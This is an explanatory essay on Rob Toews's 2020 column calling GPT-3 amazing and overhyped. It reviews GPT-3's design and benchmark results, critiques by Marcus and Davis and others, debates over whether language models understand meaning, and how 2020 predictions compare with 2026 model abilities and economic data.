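# Rob Toews on GPT-3: "Amazing and Overhyped" (2020) and His Later Writing on Language Models

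## GPT-3 and the column's verdict

Rob Toews is a venture capitalist who has written a regular column on artificial intelligence for the business magazine Forbes. In 2020 he wrote one about GPT-3, a new language model from the research company OpenAI. A language model is a program trained on text to predict what comes next, which also lets it write. Toews called GPT-3 both amazing and overhyped. Its abilities impressed him, but he thought it lacked understanding and reasoning, and he warned about the hype. The writer of this account did not consult the column's text and attributes only these three judgements to it.

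Toews is now a partner at Radical Ventures, a Toronto firm that invests in AI companies, but he did not work there in 2020, when the column appeared. Balakrishnan (2021), in *Radical Ventures expands to San Francisco with new partner*, reported his hire on 20 September 2021. He came from Highland Capital Partners, another venture capital firm, where he led the AI investments, according to Radical's co-founder Jacobs in *Radical Ventures expands leadership team*. Radical's biography page, *Rob Toews*, lists his title at Highland as principal. He probably held that post when he wrote the column, but neither source gives his start date there. Earlier he had worked on strategy at Zoox, a maker of self-driving vehicles, and on vehicle policy in the Obama White House. He has degrees in law and business from Harvard. He wrote about GPT-3 as an investor and commentator who followed the research from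 outside.

### How GPT-3 works

GPT-3 produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, on average about 0.7 of a word. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, given all the text so far. The software picks one, adds it to the end, and runs the computation again on the longer text.

In training, the model performs the same task on real text, predicting each token from those before it. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that followed, which is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. The training procedure then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, to reduce the penalty. Nobody programs in grammar or facts. *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI's announcement of the predecessor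 GPT-2, argued that varied text contains demonstrations of many tasks. A web page that sets a French sentence beside its English version, for example, demonstrates translation.

GPT-3 makes its predictions with a transformer, a neural network design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. Earlier networks worked through a sentence word by word. A transformer instead uses a mechanism called attention. For each token, it calculates how much weight to give each of the other tokens available to it (in GPT-3, only the earlier ones) and mixes in information from them accordingly. The design suits very large models because these calculations can run in parallel during training.

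GPT-3 is above all a larger version of GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, kept GPT-2's design almost unchanged but increased the number of parameters to 175 billion, ten times as many as in the largest comparable model before it. They trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, mostly from a filtered crawl of the web, with the rest from books, Wikipedia and a collection of linked web pages. They also trained seven smaller versions, the smallest with 125 million parameters, to see whether the gains followed a regular pattern. The prediction penalty fell along a smooth curve, a power law, as training used more computing power, so each tenfold increase in computing produced roughly the same proportional improvement. Improving a model by using more parameters, data and computing power is called scaling, and GPT-3 was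 the largest trial of it up to then.

GPT-3's size drew less attention from researchers than the new way people could use the model. Developers had normally needed to retrain a language model on thousands, sometimes hundreds of thousands, of labelled examples to get good results on a new task. With GPT-3, they could instead put a few examples in the prompt, the text a model is given to continue or answer, without any further training. This is called few-shot learning.

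One of the paper's demonstrations used invented words. The prompt began with a human-written definition of a "whatpu", a small furry animal from Tanzania, and a human-written sentence about travellers who saw some. It then defined doing a "farduddle" as jumping up and down very fast, and ended where an example sentence should go. GPT-3 wrote one about a little sister who got excited during a game of tag and "started doing these crazy farduddles". It correctly used the word as a plural noun, although the definition had presented it as something one does. Later, given the verb "to screeg", meaning to swing a sword at something, GPT-3 produced the past tense "screeghed" in a sentence that Brown and colleagues found slightly awkward.

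No parameter changed during any of this. The examples affected the output only while they were in the prompt, as part of the text to be continued. The model could take in at most 2,048 tokens at once, which was usually enough for 10 to 100 examples. Brown and colleagues left open how far the model learns a task afresh from the prompt and how far it recognises one from its training. They thought it probably learned to use invented words from the prompt and recognised translation from training.

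### What the paper measured

The researchers tested GPT-3 on dozens of benchmarks, standard sets of questions with known answers. One of its best results came on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage when the right word depends on the whole paragraph before it. The previous record was 68.0 per cent. GPT-3 scored 76.2 per cent with no examples, 72.5 per cent with one and 86.4 per cent with several. Nothing in the passage itself indicates that exactly one more word should follow, and the model apparently needs several examples to pick up the pattern. Some LAMBADA passages were in the training data, but when Brown and colleagues removed the suspect ones, the score changed by less than half a point.

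The news experiment was probably more startling to readers in 2020. The researchers took 25 headlines with their subtitles from a news site, had GPT-3 write an article of about 200 words for each, and asked about 80 Americans to tell the machine's articles from the real ones. The participants were right 52 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. They were right 86 per cent of the time when the articles came from a deliberately bad model. A second round with GPT-3 articles of about 500 words gave 52 per cent again. The test measured whether the articles passed for human work, not whether they were true. Brown and colleagues noted that factual errors could reveal that a machine had written an article, since the model had no access to the events behind the headline.

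GPT-3's results in arithmetic were more uneven. With examples in the prompt, it answered all 2,000 two-digit addition problems correctly and 80.2 per cent of the three-digit ones. Its accuracy fell to about a quarter with four-digit numbers and about a tenth with five-digit numbers. Memorisation explains little of its success, since a search of the training data found only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit addition problems. But if GPT-3 had firmly learned a rule for carrying digits, its accuracy would not have fallen so quickly as the numbers grew longer.

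GPT-3 failed some tests outright. The Word-in-Context benchmark tests whether a model can tell if a word means the same thing in two sentences. GPT-3 scored 49.4 per cent, no better than chance, and rewording the prompt did not help. BERT-Large, a far smaller model trained for the task, scored 69.6. GPT-3 had similar trouble judging whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers suspected this was partly because GPT-3 processes text strictly from left to right, while these tasks require looking back and comparing.

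GPT-3 could write a news story that readers took for a journalist's, but it could not tell whether two sentences used a word in the same sense. The paper also reports that GPT-3 repeated and contradicted itself in longer texts and had difficulty with everyday physics, such as whether cheese melts in a fridge. OpenAI's researchers wrote that enlarging a pure predictor would probably run into limits, and they suggested adding other methods, including training on human feedback and on images. They published this mixed assessment before most of the press covered the model.

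### Selected access and shared demonstrations

Few people could try GPT-3 that summer. The paper came out in May, and on 11 June OpenAI (2020) announced an interface that let outside developers send the model a prompt and get back a continuation. Access was limited to a private beta for users the company had approved, and it gave the risk of misuse as one reason for going slowly. By late September OpenAI (2020) had received tens of thousands of applications, and OpenAI (2021) did not drop the waiting list until November 2021.

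Everyone else saw only what the approved testers chose to post. Will Douglas Heaven collected some of their examples in *OpenAI's new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless*, published in MIT Technology Review in July 2020. The developer Arram Sabeti shared songs, short stories, press releases and technical manuals generated by GPT-3, and tweeted that using the model felt "like seeing the future". The web developer Sharif Shameem got it to write code for page layouts from plain descriptions, including one of a button that looks like a watermelon. The artist Mario Klingemann gave it a title, the name of the humorist Jerome K. Jerome and the single word "It", and it produced a passable pastiche about London society's passion for Twitter.

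These demonstrations were real, but they are weak evidence of how the model usually behaved. Dale (2020) pointed out in *GPT-3* that a tester could run the same prompt several times and publish only the best result. He cites the writer Gwern Branwen, who experimented extensively with GPT-2 and GPT-3. Branwen estimated that to find one piece of fiction worth showing, he had to look through about 100 samples from GPT-2 and about five from GPT-3. That is a twentyfold improvement, but he still rejected about four in five of GPT-3's samples. The Guardian printed an essay under a headline that credited it to a robot, and its editors explained in a note that they had assembled the text from the best parts of eight different outputs.

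Brown and colleagues had been more careful about this. They produced the sentences with invented words in one sitting and left none out, and they used a program to select the articles for the news experiment. Their figures therefore show how often GPT-3 succeeded. The posts on Twitter showed how good its successes could be, so anyone who judged GPT-3 by the posts alone was likely to think it more dependable than it was.

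### A common verdict

In December 2020, after half a year of coverage, Robert Dale, who works in language technology, wrote that GPT-3 had received far more attention than a technical advance in the field would normally get. He listed eight headlines, four of them from the technology press. MIT Technology Review's was the headline on Heaven's article. The Verge called the model "astonishingly powerful but still fighting its flaws", and Wired wrote of how far the field had come and how far it had to go. ZDNet, the earliest of the four, said only that GPT-3 hinted at the limits of language models. Dale summed up the tone as admiration tempered by an awareness of limits. The general press sounded more alarmed. The New York Times found machines "terrifyingly good" at writing. Dale added that the articles were mostly calmer than their headlines.

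The eight headlines were picked by one observer and are not a systematic survey, but other reports from the same weeks fit the pattern. BigDATAwire ended the headline of *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Generator Is Impressive* (2020) by telling readers not to expect Skynet, the murderous computer in the Terminator films. Axios' *Meet the AI that can write* (2020) suggested that GPT-3 might come to be seen as the iPhone of AI, but also described it as far from genuine intelligence. Even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that the hype had gone too far. The column's verdict that GPT-3 was amazing and overhyped matched what much of the informed press was saying in 2020.

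Writers reached this verdict for different reasons. Axios objected that GPT-3 lost coherence after a few paragraphs, and quoted an AI executive, Suraj Amonkar, who doubted that it had any grasp of what words mean. Heaven thought that even its successes lacked depth, and likened it to a huge scrapbook of text gathered from the internet. Dale thought its most serious defect was that nothing tied its statements to the truth, so a user who did not already know the answer to a question could not tell a correct reply from a false one. These are separate complaints, since a program could stay on topic for fifty pages and still get its facts wrong. Toews's headline resembles those of his contemporaries, but the resemblance does not show which of these arguments, if any, he made.

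## Whether GPT-3 understood or reasoned

The researchers who denied in print that GPT-3 understood language made three different claims. Some said that it failed at tasks that people do by understanding them. Others said that it had no internal model of the things words refer to, so even its correct answers came only from patterns of wording. Still others said that no system trained only on text could ever have such a model. Toews's judgement is compatible with all three claims.

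Failures on tasks do not establish the two larger claims. A model can fail because the question is badly worded or because the software happened to pick an unlikely token, and people fail simple questions too. One item in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) asks where Chicago is after Ali, who is facing the city, turns right. Participants did so poorly on some of the study's causal questions that the researchers tested 70 more people to see whether the errors were random. Those who saw the same question twice were moderately consistent. A person who gets the Chicago question wrong still knows what a city is. Even if GPT-3 had no internal model, that would not show that every later system trained on text must lack one.

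Some critics distinguish between these claims. *GPT-4 Can't Reason* (2023) called a later OpenAI model "utterly incapable of reasoning", but it also repeated an earlier conclusion that such systems "build genuine abstractions" and do more than parrot text.

### Marcus and Davis's tests

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis made the best-known case against GPT-3 in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, published in MIT Technology Review in August 2020. They argued that the model wrote fluent English but had very little sense of what the words meant. OpenAI had not given them access, so their colleague Douglas Summers-Stay, who did have access, ran their prompts. The article presented six failures: one each in biological, physical, social and psychological reasoning, one in tracking objects, and one non sequitur.

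Marcus and Davis put the full record of their tests online as *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*. It lists 157 runs of about 80 different prompts, most of them tried at two settings. At one, temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable next token, while the other allows some randomness. They judged 71 continuations reasonable, 70 clearly unreasonable and 16 flawed, but called these numbers "essentially meaningless". They had written the prompts to be hard. They had also tried them first on AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and thrown out every prompt that the game answered sensibly. The 45 per cent failure rate therefore does not measure how often GPT-3 failed in ordinary use. The tests do show that two people without direct access to GPT-3 could find dozens of absurd answers within a month.

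The grape juice prompt became the most famous of the prompts. In it, you have poured yourself a glass of cranberry juice and absentmindedly added a teaspoon of grape juice. It looks fine, but you have a cold and cannot smell it, and you are very thirsty. The differences between the runs show that the prompt ended at "So you" and GPT-3 supplied the rest. At temperature zero, GPT-3 wrote that you drink it and "You are now dead", and added a moral about knowing what you are drinking. At the more random setting, it wrote that the drink tasted a little funny and your brother caught you with it.

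Marcus and Davis attributed the drinker's death in GPT-3's story to the prompt's wording. They argued that sentences about sniffing a drink and swallowing it anyway often lead up to a death, and that GPT-3 stitched together variations on such text. A system that reasoned would have considered whether mixing grape juice with cranberry juice is dangerous, and the web has plenty of recipes for that mixture.

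Their full record supports this explanation better than the article does. They also ran the story with bleach, suntan lotion and lubricant in place of the grape juice. At temperature zero, the drinker went to hospital in all three of these versions and died only in the grape juice version. The ingredient apparently had little influence on the ending. In English prose, someone who absentmindedly adds something to a glass and cannot smell it is usually about to be poisoned, and GPT-3 finished the story that way. This is good evidence that GPT-3 used no information about grape juice when it wrote the original version, but it doesn't show whether GPT-3 had such information.

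### The objection about poor prompts

Marcus and Davis expected defenders of GPT-3 to reply that a better prompt would have produced a better answer, so they tried one. They told the model that some of the following actions had serious consequences while others were fine, repeated the juice story, and offered two options. GPT-3 correctly chose the safe mixture. Marcus and Davis did not accept this as proof of hidden knowledge, because a user can't know in advance which wording will work. The single answer is weak evidence for either side, since a random guess would have been right half the time and the article gives no matching answer for bleach.

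A better argument for the objection is that the most likely continuation of a sentence is not always the fact a tester has in mind. In *My Bet*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2022) discussed a prompt Marcus had used on GPT-2, which said that someone grew up in Trenton, New Jersey, and left the model to fill in the language they speak fluently. Marcus expected English, but a newer version of GPT-3 wrote Spanish. Alexander thought this was a fair guess because Americans rarely mention to each other that they are fluent in English. When he changed the sentence to be about the person's first language, the model wrote English.

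*Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, went further by changing the whole setting. It gave GPT-3 the questions GPT-2 had failed, but framed them as a conversation with the physicist Stephen Hawking, whom the prompt described as a very smart man who answers correctly even when the questions are silly. GPT-3 answered all of them well, including one about the number of cookies on two plates. The new setting made a correct answer the natural continuation of the text.

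One failed prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. But the objection does not refute the complaint about reliability, because someone who knows what grape juice is does not need to be told to answer like Stephen Hawking to get a question about it right.

### The old prompts on newer models

Alexander also retried the article's six failed prompts on the newer GPT-3. He scored it 4.5 out of 6, with four clear successes and half a mark for the prompt about a lawyer who considers wearing a bathing suit to court. This time the thirsty drinker took a sip to find out whether grape juice spoils the taste of cranberry juice.

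The results on the full set were much less flattering. Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, reran 80 prompts and judged 40 answers successful, 32 failed and 8 flawed. The success rate had risen from 45 to 50 per cent, which chance could easily produce in samples of this size. They agreed that the newer version wandered off the subject less and made subtler mistakes. But it also failed on some prompts that the old one had got right. Asked how many frogs are on a log if there were six, two leave and three join, GPT-3 answered seven in 2020 and five in 2022. They pointed out that Alexander had retried only failures, so he could not have found any deterioration. Since the answers vary from run to run, some of his failures would also have turned into successes by luck.

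Marcus replied to Alexander in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* He granted that GPT-3 was more likely than GPT-2 to answer any given question correctly, but denied that this addressed the underlying problem, which he described as "a lack of cognitive models of the world". He was now drawing a conclusion about the model's internal workings from its mistakes. Alexander had already objected to that step, arguing that if the next version corrects every example, the examples do not reveal some special quality that machines lack. The objection is fair, because mistakes are not much evidence that a system lacks a model of the world if correcting them is no evidence that it has one.

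Marcus's better point was that new failures were always easy to find. After researchers discovered that adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt improved GPT-3's scores, Davis found a question that defeated the method on his first attempt. He asked when Sally's cow, which died yesterday, would be alive again, and the model produced an answer based on the nine months it takes for a new cow to be born. Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis would find many such errors within a day of getting GPT-4. A steady supply of new errors is stronger evidence than a fixed list, which developers can correct, though it is still evidence about behaviour.

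A LessWrong post, *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* (2023), tried 15 old prompts on GPT-4, the six from the 2020 article and nine that GPT-2 had failed. GPT-4 answered all of them correctly. Commenters suspected that the prompts were so well known that they were in the training data. A similar suspicion had arisen a year earlier, when *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022), on a Columbia University statistics blog, reported that a question which had once drawn nonsense about the prices of corn and krill now drew the same sensible reply every time. But one commenter on the GPT-4 test reworded a couple of the prompts and saw no drop in performance. Another noted that the published articles contain the wrong answers, so a model that copied them would not obviously improve. The result probably reflects real progress on such questions, but 15 prompts chosen because earlier models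 had failed them cannot show how much.

### Whether words need a world

In *Word meaning in minds and machines*, Lake and Murphy (2020) asked whether the language systems of the time could serve as theories of how people represent the meanings of words. They began with an account of human word meaning, in which a word points to a concept, which is a piece of a person's knowledge of the world, and perception and action connect the concept to real things. In one example, Marjorie tells Todd that she cannot come to a reception because of Fred, and explains that Fred is her dog. Todd needs no further explanation because he knows that somebody has to feed a dog and let it out, and that dogs do not like being alone for long.

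Lake and Murphy list five things that word meanings let people do: describe what is in front of them, choose words to suit their goals, carry out requests, make sense of new combinations such as "apartment dog", and change their beliefs when told something. The language systems they discuss were fairly good at matching human judgements of which words are similar, but fell short on these five abilities. The systems depended too much on patterns in text and had too little connection to perception, or to the goals and beliefs that people express. For example, a program that receives only text cannot see a dirty knife on a dinner table and comment on it.

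This argument judges what the systems had inside against a human standard. Lake and Murphy accepted that a translation program can be useful without meeting that standard, and they discussed ways of connecting future systems to the world. Later evidence supports the narrower point that success with language does not make a program a good theory of the human mind. *CogGym* (2026) measured how closely answers in psychology experiments agreed with those of the original participants, with 1 as perfect agreement. New groups of people scored 0.84, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a recent Google model, scored 0.62. But a system could answer differently from people and still represent a good deal about the world.

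The best-known defence of the claim that text can never be enough for understanding is a 2020 thought experiment by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. An octopus eavesdrops on two people on land and learns to use their words correctly. One day it has to pick out a coconut. It knows which words appear near "coconut", but it has never had any contact with the things those words stand for, and more eavesdropping would not help.

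Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reply that this assumes what it needs to prove, that a word gets its meaning from the object it refers to. "Justice" refers to no such object, and neither does "perpetual motion machine", since no such machine can exist. A postage stamp could be made of glass, be larger than a house, or exist only as a barcode, and it would still be a stamp because of how it relates to payment, letters and delivery. Philosophers call this view conceptual role theory. If it is right, a language model has part of the meaning of "stamp" once its internal states for these ideas relate to one another in the right way. Finding out whether they do requires examining those states, because the model's training data and training task are not enough to tell.

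Text could teach a program such relations because people who had the concepts wrote the text. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon, which gravity produced. Among the experiments they cite is one by Abdou and colleagues, in which a model trained on text represented colour words in roughly the same arrangement as the colours themselves. In another, by Patel and Pavlick, a few examples linking words to real things were enough for models to line up their own structure with the real one.

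These findings are strong evidence against the idea that text can teach nothing except which words go together. They are weaker evidence about GPT-3's understanding of grape juice, since a model may represent colours well and drinks badly. Piantadosi and Hill also concede that their octopus still does not know what a coconut looks like, and that language models lack much of what Lake and Murphy ask for, including knowledge of the goals behind people's words. The remaining dispute is partly over what counts as meaning, which experiments cannot settle, although they can establish what a model represents. Lake and Murphy treat a connection to perception as a requirement for human word meaning, while Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of it.

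### The 2020 workshop

Specialists who met to discuss GPT-3 on 14 October 2020 could not agree on a definition either. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021) summarises the workshop, which brought together people from OpenAI, Stanford and other universities. The workshop's rules kept speakers anonymous.

Some participants thought understanding should include intentions, or the ability to act on requests in the real world. Others pointed out that GPT-3 did not meet even weaker standards, such as handling inputs that confuse a machine but not a person. They did not consider it enough to be mostly right if the model failed on rare but important cases. A third group thought understanding required a grasp of cause and effect. Some of them believed language models were bound to rely on accidental correlations,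 but one participant suggested that enough text would contain natural experiments, from which a model could learn causes much as economists do.

Several people objected to the question. Some said that understanding comes in degrees, and one quoted a physicist who claimed to have understood thermodynamics only the third time he taught it. Others doubted that understanding mattered for getting things done, and mentioned a man who won the French Scrabble championships without speaking French. He won with words whose meanings he did not know, so good performance does not prove understanding, just as the juice story does not disprove it.

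### Models in 2026

People no longer clearly outperform the best models on everyday questions in text. Nine people without specialist knowledge averaged 83.7 per cent on SimpleBench, a test of more than 200 multiple-choice questions about space, time and social situations, including some trick questions. The test's website said this score beat every model's, including Claude Fable's 81.9 per cent, but its operators have since crossed out that claim.

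The change in mathematics is far greater. GPT-3 had trouble adding long numbers, and djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, recalls that a few years ago people still mocked leading models because they could not multiply reliably. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic, working with internal versions of its model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Six weeks earlier OpenAI had released results on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report full solutions for 63 per cent of them and special cases for another 27 per cent. Most of the results were general proofs, and only 21 per cent were counterexamples, which a machine might find by searching through cases.

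These proofs refute the claim about failure at reasoning tasks for the leading models of 2026, at least in mathematics, though GPT-3 did fail at such tasks in 2020. They also make "cutting and pasting", Marcus and Davis's phrase for what GPT-3 did, hard to apply to its successors. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer described finding a favourite technique of his in OpenAI's solutions to two unrelated problems. He called the solutions "deeply creative". The technique was old, but choosing it for those problems took more than spotting similar wording. On Piantadosi and Hill's view, this is also evidence of meaning, because mathematical terms get their meaning from their relations to one another. The proofs are little evidence of whether the models understand everyday things such as juice or doorways.

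The best recent evidence on ordinary things is *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test by Google researchers. They wrote 544 questions that people find easy, in families of four close variants, and gave them to 18 models. In one, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8 per cent when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and variants. Small error rates explain much of that fall, because four independent answers that are each 97 per cent likely to be right will all be right about 89 per cent of the time. Marcus and Davis complained in 2020 that a user could not tell which wording would fail. The test measures that problem, which is now much smaller but has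 not gone away.

Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning before the answer helped far less there than on text. In *FlowBench* (2026), a test of spatial judgement, however, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was more accurate than people on real scenes, while people did better than all the untuned models on simulated ones. People and models answered different subsets of the questions, so the comparison is only indicative. Both tests measure performance, and these models work with images as well as text, so their scores cannot settle whether a system trained on text alone could have an internal model of the world.

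## What it meant to call GPT-3 overhyped

Calling something overhyped means that people claim more for it than is true, not just that it gets a lot of attention. Rao raised this point in *GPT-3 and A Typology of Hype* (2020) when he asked whether the buzz on Twitter amounted to hype. He admitted that many researchers, himself included, had tweeted "GPT-3" and "hype" together to keep expectations down.

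Whether GPT-3 was overhyped therefore depends on which claims we consider. In 2020 people made claims about what GPT-3 could already do, what products companies could build on it, and what its successors would become, and some of these could be exaggerated even if others were not. We do not know how many of these Toews's warning covered. His view that GPT-3 lacked understanding and reasoning is about the model as it was in 2020, and someone could hold it while expecting a great deal from the products or the successors.

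### Present ability

The boldest claims about GPT-3 were plainly false. On 20 July 2020, Adam Smith wrote in The Independent that some people saw the tool as a threat to industry, or even thought it was showing self-awareness (quoted in Mind Matters, 2020). Altman had tweeted the day before that "the GPT-3 hype is way too much". He called the model impressive but said it had serious weaknesses and sometimes made very silly mistakes. Tech Brew's *GPT-3 Generates Hype in Closed Beta* (2020) gave examples from a test by the developer Kevin Lacker, in which GPT-3 answered that a pencil is heavier than a toaster and that there are three bonks in a quoit.

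Altman was about to sell access to GPT-3, so his criticism of it carries some weight. But he also wrote that AI was going to change the world and that GPT-3 was "just a very early glimpse", which lowered expectations for GPT-3 while raising them for later models. He made the same distinction between present and future AI in June 2023, when Fortune (2023) quoted him as calling AI "wildly overhyped in the short term".

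Dale complained about selected outputs and untrue statements, and also objected to a passage in Vox that said GPT-3 could answer medical questions correctly but warned readers not to trust all its answers. Dale replied that if you know you can't trust some of the answers, you can't trust any of them. This was close to right for GPT-3, because its wrong answers were as fluent as its right ones. It is too strong as a general rule, since people get good use out of fallible sources when they know where the errors tend to be.

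Max Woolf, who wrote one of the more careful early assessments, judged 30 to 40 per cent of the tweets he generated with GPT-3 funny enough to use, compared with 5 to 10 per cent for GPT-2. In a passage that Willison (2020) quoted, Woolf called this a massive improvement but pointed out that it still meant a failure rate of 60 to 70 per cent.

Gwern Branwen thought that researchers had instead underrated the model. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* he complained that the GPT-3 paper had drawn remarkably little interest in May. He argued that bad prompts and the way GPT-3 splits text into tokens had lowered its benchmark scores, especially in arithmetic and common sense, and that the standard tests did not measure most of what was new about it.

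Branwen's argument is about what GPT-3 could do at its best, and Woolf's figures measure how often it did that, so both can be right. GPT-3 was overhyped in the talk of self-awareness and in the impression its best demonstrations gave, but not in OpenAI's own paper, which reported its failures along with its successes.

### Products

By early August, a list of GPT-3 applications described by Synced (2020) included a recipe creator, a generator of Google ads, a writer of comedy sketches and an all-purpose function for Excel. Dale sorted such products by whether the output had to be true and whether a person would check it.

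Dale had no objection to fiction, poetry or dialogue for fantasy games, provided readers knew where the text came from. He also thought writing aids were fairly safe. OthersideAI turned an outline into a full email, and Copy.ai turned a product description into advertising copy. In each case the user could accept, edit or reject the result. He considered programs that answered questions or gave advice "a risk too far". One of them, FitnessAI, was already answering questions about exercise, and he did not see how anyone could guarantee that it would never cause an injury.

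The hard cases were those where a person sees the output but cannot judge it. Dale mentioned a demonstration that turned legal language into plain English. The people who most need such a tool are the least able to notice its mistakes. He compared it to machine translation, which most people would trust for the gist of a news article but not for a binding contract. Even a lawyer who could correct the text might come to rely on it too much. Dale concluded that GPT-3 became less suitable the more a use depended on the output being true.

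This was sound advice about GPT-3, but it would have misled an investor about what people would want, because the product that made language models famous was a general question-answerer. Branwen missed this too, predicting in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* in May 2022 that the large technology companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and its success pushed rivals to give the public access to theirs. Branwen later marked the prediction as his most important error. He described ChatGPT as a somewhat improved version of an existing model with a more convenient web interface, and said that nobody inside or outside OpenAI had foreseen how popular it would become.

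Popularity is still a poor measure of economic effect. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported in December that 25.0 per cent of US business establishments use AI, according to the latest Census Bureau survey figures. Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60 per cent. Adoption is 2.3 percentage points higher than firms predicted six months earlier. But in McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, only 37 per cent of respondents reported some effect on earnings, the same share as the year before, according to ITPro's *A striking finding this year is the gap between individual gains*.

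The predicted threat to industry has not materialised on anything like the scale that excited users imagined in 2020. Economists at Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that US companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026. The count is probably too low because it leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. The same economists estimated that construction linked to data centres had added 319,000 jobs above trend since 2022. Lichtenberg concluded that AI so far looks more like an investment boom than a productivity revolution. All these figures cover AI in general, and nobody in 2020 offered a forecast precise enough to check against them. A quarter of businesses have found a use for the technology, but most of the companies McKinsey surveyed cannot yet see its effect in their earnings.

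One explanation is that organisations change slowly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that it will affect society only as fast as people and organisations change. In their example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but new drugs must still go through clinical trials, which take years. On this view, small economic effects are not evidence that the technology is weak. In an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet.

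Another explanation, suggested by Dale's worry about truth, is that checking the output uses up much of the time the model saves. The adoption figures fit both explanations, because computing firms are quick to take up new software and can also run a piece of code to see whether it works. Kapoor and colleagues themselves see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers. Slow organisations are therefore probably only part of the explanation. The Axios columnists VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *We're living in an AI twilight zone*, still found the technology "underwhelming in daily use", though its trajectory terrified them.

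### The successors

The argument about GPT-3's successors began within days of the GPT-3 paper's release. The blogger nostalgebraist, who worked in language technology and had used GPT-2 enthusiastically, published *GPT-3: a disappointing paper* in late May 2020. He considered GPT-2 a real advance because it had shown what a much larger transformer could do, and he thought GPT-3 was the same demonstration repeated at a larger scale.

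He also doubted few-shot learning. If GPT-3 really learned a task from the prompt, its scores should have kept rising with more examples. On SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, they rose with the first example and then barely changed. The arithmetic tests puzzled him more. OpenAI's researchers had given the model 50 solved problems before each question, and he asked what it could learn from the fiftieth that it had not learned from the first 49. The model would not need the examples if it had learned addition in training, and he thought it very unlikely that it had the general reasoning ability to work out addition from the examples alone. The experiment with invented words impressed him, and he could not see why the researchers had tested only six.

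These are criticisms of a paper, and most do not depend on what came later. Looking back, nostalgebraist still stood by the main ones. He withdrew his remark that this was about the least interesting transformer paper imaginable in 2020, and admitted he had not realised that OpenAI seriously meant people to use prompts for practical work. In a later post, *larger language models may disappoint you*, he forecast that people would make wonderful things with bigger models, but that the models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not. He predicted that they would remain weak at abstract reasoning compared with their other abilities, and that "little will come of it".

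Branwen drew the opposite conclusion from the same paper. He described the scaling hypothesis as the idea that intelligence can emerge from simple networks and simple training if the networks, the data and the computing power are large enough. He had expected the gains from scaling to tail off by about 100 billion parameters, but they continued with GPT-3, which was well past that size.

A smooth curve only shows that the model is getting better at predicting text, so Branwen also needed a reason to think that better prediction would bring new abilities. His example was arithmetic. A network can store thousands of solved sums in the space a general method of addition would need, so early in training memorising works better. But the web contains far too many sums to store, and with enough data and a large enough network, the most compact way to predict them all is to add. He thought more general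 skills would develop in the same way, including the ability to pick up a new task from examples. GPT-3's own arithmetic, which broke down on longer numbers, was at best an early sign of this.

In *Are We in an AI Overhang?*, from July 2020, Andy Jones, a machine learning researcher in London, defined an overhang as a period in which people can already build a transformative AI but have not noticed that they can. GPT-3 had cost perhaps $5 million in computing and another $10 million in labour. Google, Amazon and Microsoft together spent very roughly $100 billion a year on research and capital equipment, so he argued that any of them could afford $1 billion for a model 100 times larger. He expected GPT-3 to prompt such projects within months.

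Jones considered what might prevent this. He thought there was enough text, since the world's books alone hold more than the 10 trillion tokens that a model 1,000 times larger would need. Chips were a tighter constraint. GPT-3 had used the equivalent of about 1 per cent of the data-centre chips that Nvidia, the main supplier, sold in a quarter, so several projects 100 times larger could exhaust the supply. He noted that OpenAI's researchers expected their scaling trend to break down not far beyond GPT-3's size, but suspected that models able to read longer passages would get past that point.

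The projects did not arrive within months. Nine months later, Jones called his own post "pretty 'shrill'" and said that persuading the people with the budgets was much harder than he had thought. Branwen had doubted that GPT-3 would start an arms race at all, and he was right until ChatGPT. By Goldman's figures, companies around the world will spend more than $1 trillion on AI equipment and facilities in 2026, about ten times the combined budget that Jones had thought large enough to pay for the leap. Jones was right that the money was available, but companies took longer to spend it than he expected.

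The claim that GPT-3's successors were overhyped has held up worst of the three. According to the standfirst of Heaven's article, the model "won't bring us closer to true intelligence". Language models descended from that work now prove famous theorems, so one can no longer say that little came of their abstract reasoning.

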